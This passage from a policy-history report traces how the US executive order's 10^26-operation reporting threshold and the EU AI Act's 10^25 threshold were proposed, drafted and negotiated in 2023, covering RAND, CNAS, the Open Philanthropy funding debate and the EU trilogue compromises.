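| 8 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 32 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

Developers in 2023 mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. At that precision, Matheny's April figure was equivalent to 6.3 × 10^25 ordinary operations, and the June figure was 1.6 times higher. Taken literally, the two thresholds would be equal only for 10-bit numbers, which nobody used.

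However, they are probably the same threshold after rounding. Matheny gave all his figures as examples, in round powers of ten, and the power of ten closest to 6.3 × 10^25 is 10^26. If he had wanted to cover fewer models in June than in April, he would probably have raised the figures for chips and parameters too, and he didn't.

A submission from the think tank CNAS supports this reading. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, wrote that, as of June 2023, a threshold for the next generation of models would be around 10^27 bit operations, and that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million. Tim Fist was also an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out within a few weeks of the submission. Its example, also meant to cover the next generation of models, is 10^26 ordinary operations,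 at an estimated cost of nearly $100 million or more.

The conversion can also be used to check the memo's statement that 10^27 bit operations lay just beyond the frontier. According to its technical appendix, the most capable models then required several thousand state-of-the-art chips for over a month. If that means 5,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take 5.1 × 10^24 operations, or 8 × 10^25 bit operations, a twelfth of the threshold. With the older A100s it would be about a fortieth. The statement may refer to a much larger run than the appendix describes, perhaps that of GPT-4, whose training details OpenAI had kept secret. Otherwise "just beyond" was a loose description of a threshold at least ten times higher than the frontier.

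Dropping the word "bit" meant that a developer could reach the threshold sooner by using shorter numbers, which chips process faster. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits reaches 10^26 operations in about half the time on the same hardware. The number of bit operations for a given amount of chip time stays roughly the same. Counting bit operations therefore tracked hardware use more closely, but counting operations was easier to explain and matched how AI researchers report their training runs.

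### What the White House heard in July

CNAS sent its submission, dated 20 July, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked the public in May for advice on national priorities for AI. Fist and colleagues made much the same case for a compute threshold as *Frontier AI Regulation* did. They recommended that the government keep its thresholds flexible and also assess individual models, because better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold.

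In their view, the simplest licensing system would require a licence for any training run above a set compute threshold. They thought the threshold could slowly rise as safety measures improved, so that the rule wouldn't hold back smaller companies. The adjustment for algorithmic progress in *Frontier AI Regulation* would instead lower the threshold over time.

The CNAS submission also contains an idea missing from Matheny's testimony. Once a government has chosen a training threshold, it can identify and track the data centres that could deliver that much compute within a given time or budget. A footnote suggests two limits, one in total operations for trained models and another in operations per second for cloud computing. The executive order uses the same two kinds of limit. The footnote gives no figure for operations per second, so it could explain the form of the order's cluster threshold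 but not its size.

Other advice to OSTP was less specific. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* called the scope of frontier regulation "challenging" to define and suggested that licences might be needed in the future.

On 21 July, the day after CNAS's submission, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities and protect unreleased model parameters from theft. The commitments set no numerical threshold. Those that concerned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

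This scope resembles CNAS's threshold for "the next generation" because both exclude existing models and cover the ones that come next. It would have been hard to apply as a legal rule, because a company can't be sure before training that a model will be more powerful overall than its rivals, and the standard changes each time somebody releases a better one. A fixed number of operations avoids both problems, though it measures something other than power. An official who wanted to turn the July commitments into a binding rule would have had good reason to look for a number just above the operations used in the largest existing training run.

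### Alstott's explanation in September

Alstott, who had worked on technology policy at OSTP and the National Security Council before joining RAND, testified to a Senate homeland security subcommittee on 19 September. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposed requiring developers of powerful AI to maintain security procedures during and after training to prevent theft or leaks of their models. The requirement could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Alstott described as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

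This is the only reason given alongside the 10^26 figure in any of the RAND testimony, and it concerns the size of existing models. Alstott didn't argue that danger begins at that level. If "several" means three to five, Alstott believed the largest existing run had used between 2 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 operations. In the transcript, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), Alstott gave the comparison without the number, telling the senators that the threshold could be models "several times larger than any AI system made today". The comparison seems to have been the actual proposal, with 10^26 as its numerical form at the time.

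Alstott also wanted the same frontier projects to go through an independent assessment, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and thought the government could hold back models that weren't safe enough, an arrangement close to licensing. Companies would have to report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, ten times Matheny's figure. Alstott's proposal dropped the parameter count.

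Between June and September, RAND's training figure stayed at 10^26 while the duty attached to it grew from reporting to security rules and outside review. Heim and Koessler argue that heavier duties call for higher thresholds, so by their reasoning the figure should have risen. The unchanged figure suggests that the size of existing models determined it and that nobody was weighing it against the burden on developers.

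### The thresholds in the order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Section 4.2(b) set interim reporting thresholds that applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce was also required to keep its definition up to date. It had proposed a rule but not finished it when Trump revoked the order, so the interim thresholds were the only ones that ever applied.

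They cover:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second, that has a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

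(Some plain-text copies, including AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lose the superscripts, so the main threshold appears as "1026".)

The table sets the order beside the earlier proposals.

| Date in 2023 | Proposal | Training run | Cluster | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between April and July | *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips | Licence |
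| 19 April | Matheny, Senate | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips | Report |
| 22 June | Matheny, House | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | Report |
| July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | 10^26 operations | None | Safety rules |
| 20 July | Fist and colleagues | 10^27 bit operations | Operations per second, no figure | Licence |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | More powerful than released models | None | Testing and security promises |
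| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips | Security rules and review; report for clusters |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology) | 10^20 operations per second | Report |

Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of these figures. The earlier proposals suggest a reason for 10^26 but offer very little to explain the biological threshold. The memo and the RAND testimony both express serious concern about biological weapons, but neither has a separate compute figure for biological models. The memo said the government should identify data that could speed up the design of such weapons and deal with it "as a separate effort". Alstott's numerical proposal on biology was for suppliers to screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs.

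A lower figure for biology makes sense in principle, because a specialised model could be dangerous in its own field with far less training than a general one. But the same reasoning would support 10^22 or 10^24 as well as 10^23. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford, so the usual defence of a high threshold, that it spares academics and small companies, doesn't apply to this one.

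The biological threshold also fits awkwardly with the rest of the order. The order requires reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, are useful in a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model trained mainly on protein sequences might meet none of the first three conditions. Whoever added the 10^23 figure wanted to cover a kind of model that the definition was not written for.

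A cluster at the order's limit would take 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or 23 to 39 days at a realistic utilisation of 30% to 50%. The drafters may have followed the method CNAS described, choosing a training threshold and then asking which clusters could reach it within a few weeks. They may equally have picked another round power of ten. Nothing in the order shows which they did.

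The order's cluster threshold, a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, is much higher than RAND proposed. The order doesn't specify the length of the numbers, so reaching the threshold takes about 100,000 H100s if 16-bit operations are counted, or about half as many if 8-bit operations are. At 40% utilisation, Alstott's 10,000 chips would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, and Matheny's 1,000 would take eight years. Under RAND's figures, the government would have had early notice of many clusters, while the order covered only those that could cross the training threshold within about a month.

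A company could therefore train a model above 10^26 without owning a cluster large enough to report. A cluster of 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the limit, could do it in just under four months. The company would still have to report the model, so the gap mattered little for US developers. It mattered more in section 4.2(c), which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Under the interim test there, a model counted only if it both required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 per second, so a model that a foreign customer trained on those 25,000 H100s would not have counted.

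The legal basis also links the order to the memo, whose author had named section 4555 of title 50 of the US Code, the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, as a way to track AI hardware and perhaps training runs. Section 4.2 of the order cites the Act without saying which part it relies on, but Bullock and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on section 4555, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows the statute's wording.

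The choice of statute limited what the order could require. A power to collect information can support a duty to report but not a licence. The memo drew the same distinction, and looked to export controls, the Atomic Energy Act, conditions on federal funding or new legislation as the legal basis for licences. A number first suggested as a trigger for licences could therefore become a trigger for reports without anyone reconsidering it.

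The order and the memo both rely on the Defense Production Act, which is only weak evidence that one led to the other. Matheny had publicly recommended the Act in April, and any government lawyer looking for a way to make companies hand over information would have found the provision quickly. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries important to national defence, and published one such assessment of the American AI sector in 1994.

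## Accounts of who drafted the US reporting requirement

In mid-December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped to write it. This is more direct evidence of a link between RAND and the order than a shared statute or a matching number. According to Bordelon, RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting requirement and its thresholds. Alstott had suggested the 10^26 figure to the Senate in September. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, repeated Bordelon's claims in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

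### RAND's reply

RAND acknowledges helping but describes its help as limited. A spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly admitted that RAND assisted with the drafting. Both statements can be true if RAND's staff did the work and Matheny didn't. Matheny had recommended both 10^26 operations and the use of the Defense Production Act to Congress, so "no role" can only refer to the drafting.

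The dispute over "written drafts" and "initial recommendations" is also smaller than it looks, because an outside expert recommending a legal provision will often send proposed wording, which officials may then keep, rewrite or discard. Only comparing RAND's text with the signed order would show how much survived, and neither Cruz nor the press coverage of Bordelon's story reproduces any of RAND's text.

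In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who directed a small RAND centre on biological threats and new technology, said that Politico's article was "written with a conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo had co-written a RAND report on protecting model parameters from theft, and the order required companies to describe how they protected theirs. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it, and that its provisions on protecting parameters came from the voluntary commitments the White House had announced in July.

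That explains the security provisions well, but not the compute threshold. The July commitments contain no number, so whoever put 10^26 into the order got it somewhere else.

### Did the order adopt all six of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz made a stronger claim than Bordelon did, writing that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given in Senate testimony in 2023. A footnote cites Alstott's testimony and the order for comparison but doesn't match up the provisions. The order's text in the Federal Register matches the testimony less fully than Cruz claimed.

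1. **Large computing clusters.** Alstott wanted owners to report them, secure them against hackers and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. The order required owners to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster, as Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* explains. It didn't require them to secure the clusters. The identity checks were for foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Biden's message to Congress, White House's *House Document 118-75*, justified them as a response to malicious hacking from abroad. This is a partial match.
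2. **Security for frontier models.** Alstott wanted developers to maintain procedures that would prevent the theft or leak of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the order, developers had to tell the government what protections they used. A company with poor security would have complied by saying so.
3. **Independent assessment.** Alstott wanted outside review before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe model. The order required developers to share the results of their red-team tests, and it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for such tests, according to EPIC's *Summary*. Nobody outside the company had to approve anything, and the government gained no power to stop a release.
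4. **A safe harbour for sharing safety problems.** Alstott wanted companies and government to be able to report problems with their AI systems to one another and work on solutions. The order has no general provision of this kind. The closest is a programme in section 8 for collecting reports of clinical errors caused by AI in health care, which has little to do with frontier models.
5. **Customer checks for gene synthesis.** Alstott wanted suppliers of made-to-order genetic material, and of the machines that produce it, to verify who their customers were. Section 4.4 directed the White House science office to write a framework that would encourage suppliers to screen customers and orders. Agencies that fund biological research would then require the people they funded to buy from suppliers that followed it.
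6. **Screening of genetic sequences.** Alstott wanted suppliers to check any sequence above a certain length for its potential to cause disease. The same framework covers this, but the order sets no length and doesn't oblige every supplier to take part.

Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in the order. The exception is the safe harbour, unless one counts the health care programme. Cruz's claim is roughly right about the subjects but wrong about the substance, because Alstott mostly asked for duties to act, such as securing a cluster or submitting to a review, while the order's duties on AI developers were almost all duties to report. The limits of the Defense Production Act probably explain much of this difference.

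The overlap in subjects is still some evidence of borrowing. Alstott's one-page list and section 4 of the order both cover computing clusters, model theft and mail-order DNA, which is an unusual combination. But this isn't proof. Government interest in DNA screening was much older, and the health department had published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. The resemblance also can't show whose ideas came first. Alstott testified to the Senate on 19 September, less than six weeks before the signing, and if RAND was already sending drafts to the White House by then, the testimony may describe ideas that officials were already considering.

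Cruz also overstated the order's scope when he wrote that it let officials monitor all companies "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". The reporting requirement applied only to companies working on models above the thresholds, and Alstott said no existing general model had come close to 10^26. Most of the order is outside section 4. Its preamble discusses discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, and lists the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among the steps the order builds on. Bordelon's report about RAND's drafts is mainly about section 4, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that RAND wrote the whole order.

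### The funding from Open Philanthropy

Critics also objected to RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy, which made two gifts to it in 2023, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The first was $5.5 million in April, which Matheny used to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The second was $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The two gifts add up to the $16 million in Cruz's letter.

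Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, which would have to report its models if they crossed the threshold. Matheny was one of the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the company's directors. Many of the people involved had ties to effective altruism, including, according to Politico, Matheny and Alstott. Members of the movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, often worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

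Cruz got some of this wrong. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company owned or ran it. In September 2024 he also described Matheny as a current trustee, citing a year-old announcement, although VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023. That error doesn't remove the concern, because Matheny was a trustee while officials were writing the order.

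Any effect the money had on the number is harder to judge. A threshold as high as 10^26 spared smaller competitors, and the reporting requirement would have applied first to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A critic could reply that a reporting requirement creates the systems needed for stricter rules later, and that Alstott was openly asking for stricter rules. That worry about the policy's direction is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a threshold of 3 × 10^25.

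### Buchanan's appointment and his reasons for focusing on compute

These organisations were also linked through the White House. Matheny, who had founded CSET, held several senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022, and Alstott worked with him at OSTP and the National Security Council before both moved to RAND. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other bodies. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its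 funding.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding doesn't show that anyone dictated Buchanan's opinions. Its story concerns his hiring and the restrictions on chip exports to China, not the 2023 order. The documents therefore add information about who knew whom, but not about section 4.

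In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that the scaling laws had persuaded him between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would decide how fast AI advanced. He cited a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, and GPT-3, released the same year, as further evidence that large investments in training paid off. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He then joined a small group in the White House who shared this view, and they spent 2021 and 2022 putting the chip export controls in place.

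On this account, the White House team was focused on compute two or three years before RAND's 2023 proposals, and nobody had to talk officials into it. Buchanan was recalling events long afterward, and he disclosed in the interview that he now advises Anthropic and other companies. But his 2020 article and the paper on the AI triad are evidence from the time that he held this view before entering government. The account doesn't explain why the threshold was 10^26, since someone who believes that compute drives progress could just as easily choose 10^25 or 10^27.

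Buchanan said that, for the export controls, he would have preferred to use in 2022 the measure of chip performance that the government adopted only in 2023, and that with anything so technical he would like another chance "to get technical parameters right". His remarks were about chips rather than training runs, but they suggest that officials at the time were confident about the general policy, less sure of the exact parameters, and expected to revise them. The order similarly treated its own figures as interim thresholds for the Commerce Department to replace.

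In a December 2024 interview, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI", including in the executive order. This fits a duty only to report. He also called the administration's approach "no AI regulation", which is an overstatement because the reports were compulsory. When the interviewer mentioned a panellist's view that the order and a later national security memorandum read like the work of two different administrations, Buchanan replied that the same people had written them. This is weak evidence against RAND's involvement, because he was defending the policy's consistency and had no reason to list outside contributors.

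### Technical help or outside influence?

People who see RAND's work as ordinary technical assistance and people who see it as improper influence agree on most of the facts. RAND's staff had expertise that few officials had, they sent material to the White House, and section 4 resembled what they had recommended. The two groups disagree about whether officials would have reached much the same policy without RAND.

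There is a good case that they would have. RAND has advised the government for about 75 years and runs four federally funded research centres, so a request to its researchers was not unusual. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that technical knowledge is especially valuable in this kind of policy, whether it comes from an official or a think tank author. By mid-2023 CNAS was also recommending a compute threshold to the White House, and the July commitments had already singled out models more powerful than any on the market. Officials had the authority to reject any draft. The order does not mention independent review or holding back unsafe models, which suggests that officials rejected, or were never offered, the most demanding parts of Alstott's programme.

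The opposing case doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. Officials asked for advice from former colleagues, some of whom had helped to hire them, and one foundation supported many of the institutions involved. Their requests for help are less reassuring because they and their advisers came from the same small circle. Nevo unintentionally supported this point when he told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. That is an innocent explanation for the connections, but it also means that officials were choosing from a narrow pool of experts, who may have shared assumptions that others would have questioned. One such assumption is that the rules should focus on future models with catastrophic potential instead of the harms of existing ones, which leads naturally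 to a threshold above every existing model.

RAND probably shaped the form of section 4, but the White House was already interested in compute. The shared funding does not mean the policy was wrong, though competent experts could reasonably have had other priorities.

### What the AI companies asked for

The companies' public requests in 2023 went beyond what the order required. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability. When a senator asked how to set the threshold, Altman said compute would be the easiest measure, although he would prefer one based on what models could do. He gave no figure. Later that month Microsoft called for licences for highly capable models and for the large data centres that host them.

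The order did not require licences, so the White House didn't simply adopt what these companies were publicly asking for. Their requests also don't suggest a particular number. The closest connection between the companies and 10^26 is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which some of their employees co-wrote, but it was a research paper, not a company request.

Public testimony can't show what company representatives told officials in private. Buchanan called lobbying a very important part of how the US government makes decisions, and said his colleagues had resisted a fair amount of it. His main example was Nvidia, which opposed the export controls. Nvidia sells chips and had different interests from a company that trains models, so its failure to stop those controls is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google influenced a reporting threshold.

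### Who chose 10^26?

Alstott's September testimony comes closest to a drafter's explanation of the number. He gave it while the administration was preparing the order, and if Bordelon's report is right, he helped supply text for section 4. His reason for 10^26 was that it was several times the compute of any existing system. That makes it more likely that the order's drafters had the same reason, but Alstott was explaining a proposed security rule to senators, and the White House may have chosen the figure for other reasons.

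The 10^26 figure most likely reached the order through RAND, which had publicly recommended it in June and September and whose staff then reportedly worked on the section that contains it. RAND may not have originated the figure, since its staff could have picked it up elsewhere. The order also departs from RAND's testimony by setting a much higher threshold for clusters and adding a separate one for biological models. Either RAND's private drafts differed from its public recommendations or officials changed the numbers, and whoever set those two thresholds had the opportunity to reconsider 10^26 as well.

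Journalists and participants have named people, organisations and drafts, but none of the accounts told here identifies who settled on the number. Dated drafts and the correspondence about them could show who did. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to identify everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his five requests, which also covered federal grants and meetings. As the committee's senior minority member at the time, he could ask for documents but not compel RAND to produce them. Even a complete answer might name the drafters without explaining why they used that number, since a round number that already appeared in several proposals could have passed from one draft to the next without anyone having to defend it.

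## The drafts and official explanations behind the EU's 10^25

The European figure has a longer paper trail than the American one, because three institutions had to agree on it and journalists obtained many of the drafts. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position, and all three bodies then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency passes to a different government every six months. Spain held it in the second half of 2023, when the negotiators added a compute threshold to the AI Act, whose first draft did not mention the size of AI models.

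### From uses to models, 2021 to June 2023

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, classified AI by its use. It would have banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones such as sorting job applicants, and required some transparency for others, such as chatbots. The Commission expected the high-risk rules to cover between 5% and 15% of AI applications. A company that trained a model for others to build on would only have had to cooperate with whoever sold the finished product.

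General-purpose models didn't suit this scheme, since the same model can write a poem, screen job applications and write code. The legal analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how successive Council presidencies took different approaches. Slovenia's excluded general-purpose AI in November 2021, and France's brought it back the next year for systems that might have high-risk uses. Under the Czech presidency, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position extended some of the high-risk rules to developers of general-purpose AI and postponed the details. A developer could avoid those rules altogether by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

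Parliament took longer, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT. In an open letter in April 2023, Members of the European Parliament (2023) promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked President Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit on AI. Parliament's position of 14 June put those rules in a new Article 28b. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, with help from independent experts. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models*, they would also have to register their models in an EU database, and developers of generative AI would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

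These duties applied to every foundation model, whatever its size. In Parliament's June 2023 text, training compute was only something a developer had to disclose when registering a model, and nobody had yet used it as a threshold.

### The autumn proposals for tiers

The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, while Parliament wanted to regulate all foundation models. A tiered law could satisfy both by putting light duties on every model and heavier ones on a few. The EU had recently passed such a law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which gives all online platforms some duties and adds more for those with over 45 million users in the EU. Gulf News made this comparison during the AI talks.

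Negotiators needed a way to identify the top tier of models without counting users, as one can for online platforms, because a new model has none. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, offered one on 27 September in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). The report proposed separate rules for generative AI systems, ordinary general-purpose models, and a cutting-edge class that it called Type II. The classes differed in how general a model's abilities were. Since nobody had a good measure of generality, the report recommended using training compute as an approximation until something better was available.

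The Future Society estimated that about ten companies were developing Type II models and more than 400 were offering generative AI systems. Its summary doesn't include a number of operations. But a compute threshold that covered ten companies in September 2023 would have had to be well below 10^25, since the largest openly documented training run that autumn, Falcon-180B's, used just over a third of that.

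RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, also sent the negotiators a paper in favour of compute thresholds. RCG argued that limiting the rules to a handful of developers could justify stricter requirements. It cited the same research that American proposals relied on, including Shavit's paper on verifying training runs, and suggested building a threshold on Parliament's disclosure rule.

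At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested a tiered approach in which all foundation models should follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and an upper tier might also face outside audits, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). On 17 October the Spanish presidency circulated a paper on possible compromises. Euractiv, the news site where Luca Bertuzzi covered the negotiations, saw the paper.

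The clearest surviving description of the Spanish paper comes from its opponents. The European AI Forum, a federation of national AI associations, responded on 24 October with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. According to the Forum's response, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the paper proposed transparency rules for all foundation models and extra duties for "very capable" ones, defined by computing power measured in FLOPS. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with large numbers of business or private users. The Forum wrongly expanded FLOPS as operations per second, as ABC News did with the American order, and gave no figure.

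A compute threshold was therefore part of the presidency's plans by 17 October at the latest, thirteen days before Biden signed the executive order.

### France, Germany and Italy object

After the trilogue of 24 October, agreement on tiers seemed close, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain then drafted detailed obligations and renamed the top tier "high-impact" foundation models. Euractiv revealed the draft on 7 November. The next day Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, circulated a reply with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models.

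By the middle of the month, several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *Co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models and general-purpose AI systems*. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy argued that the danger came from how people applied AI and that the law shouldn't regulate the technology itself. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first, Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported. They called this "mandatory self-regulation". DigitalEurope, which represents large technology companies, welcomed the paper, Kelly reported in *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*.

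Their economic argument was that strict rules would put French and German developers at a disadvantage. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* reports that the dispute threatened the whole law. Others wanted the rules to cover foundation models themselves. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes an analogy with telecoms, in which a foundation model is like a wholesale network that other companies resell. Regulating only the resellers would leave out the firm that controls the product.

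On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that applied the tiers to "general-purpose AI" and introduced codes of practice for models with "systemic risk". The three governments got their codes, while Parliament kept binding duties for the top tier. The governments still didn't support the Spanish presidency's text when the member states' ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. apDC's *AI Act’s COREPER mandates, CRA final agreement* (2023) quotes the presidency's note for the last trilogue, which described the provisions as containing "only very limited obligations".

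### How 10^25 got into the text

*GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), the fourth version of a compromise on general-purpose AI, is dated 6 December, the day the last trilogue began. It would have presumed that a model had "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators provisionally accepted the rules on these models, including the 10^25 threshold, during the first part of the trilogue, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which summarised a Euractiv report of 7 December. They agreed on the whole Act on 8 December, and the threshold didn't change in the months of legal editing that followed.

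*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written within weeks of the deal, provides the best evidence of the other thresholds considered. It reports that negotiators debated thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 before settling on 10^25. The range comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), an account by an organisation that was lobbying for tiers, not an official record.

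The bottom of this range, 10^21 operations, makes no sense as a definition of the most advanced models. Llama 2 took more than 800 times as much compute, and a run of 10^21 operations would cost about $700 at Heim and Koessler's price for chips. The low figures probably belonged to the boundary between general-purpose models and other models. The Commission later used 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. That leaves 10^26 as the most likely alternative to 10^25 for the upper tier.

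After the deal, the German AI Association complained that negotiators had "tightened" the compute criterion in the last trilogue (KI Bundesverband, 2023), which gives some support to the idea that the threshold was lowered from 10^26 to 10^25. But the association may have meant only that compute had become the automatic trigger, when earlier drafts had treated it as one criterion among several. The 10^26 figure was probably an option at some stage, but it's less certain that it was ever the working figure in a draft.

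Neither account names the person or delegation behind the final number. Parliament's negotiators had the clearest motive for lowering the threshold, since they had wanted duties for every foundation model. The French, German and Italian governments would have had reason to resist. The Commission could also have proposed the figure, since it wrote the November compromise and its 2021 draft had no tiers, which left it no earlier position on them to defend.

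Public estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known frontier model, slightly above 10^25 operations. The EU therefore set its threshold at the nearest power of ten below GPT-4, whereas the United States had chosen the nearest one above it, 10^26.

### Did the EU copy the US order?

People often describe the European threshold as an adaptation of the American one, and there are reasons to think so. Biden signed the order more than five weeks before the final trilogue, so EU negotiators almost certainly knew its threshold. Both laws count total operations and use a round power of ten, and 10^26 was the top of the range that negotiators reportedly considered. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, offered its own compromise text on 1 December and openly borrowed the text's red-teaming requirement from the order.

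The strong form of the claim is wrong, because Spain had already proposed on 17 October that the top tier be defined by compute, and The Future Society had suggested this in September. The structure of the EU rules also has European origins. The tiers resemble those of the Digital Services Act, and a developer's right to contest its classification resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online companies.

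The EU and US governments were reading the same small body of research, so Europeans didn't need the order to find the figure 10^26. It had appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites that paper as the prominent precedent for a fixed threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also notes that the EU adopted the earlier paper's "simple" approach, and raises the question of how the EU's lower number relates to that paper's idea of sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

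The EU arrived at the idea of a compute trigger separately from the order, though the research behind the order also influenced it. The order may well have affected the number, most plausibly by giving negotiators a reference point that they then lowered. The two thresholds also had different purposes, so 10^25 was not simply a copy. A European threshold of 10^26 would have left the new class of "systemic risk" models empty on the day of the agreement, whereas American advisers such as Alstott wanted an empty class.

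### How the threshold works

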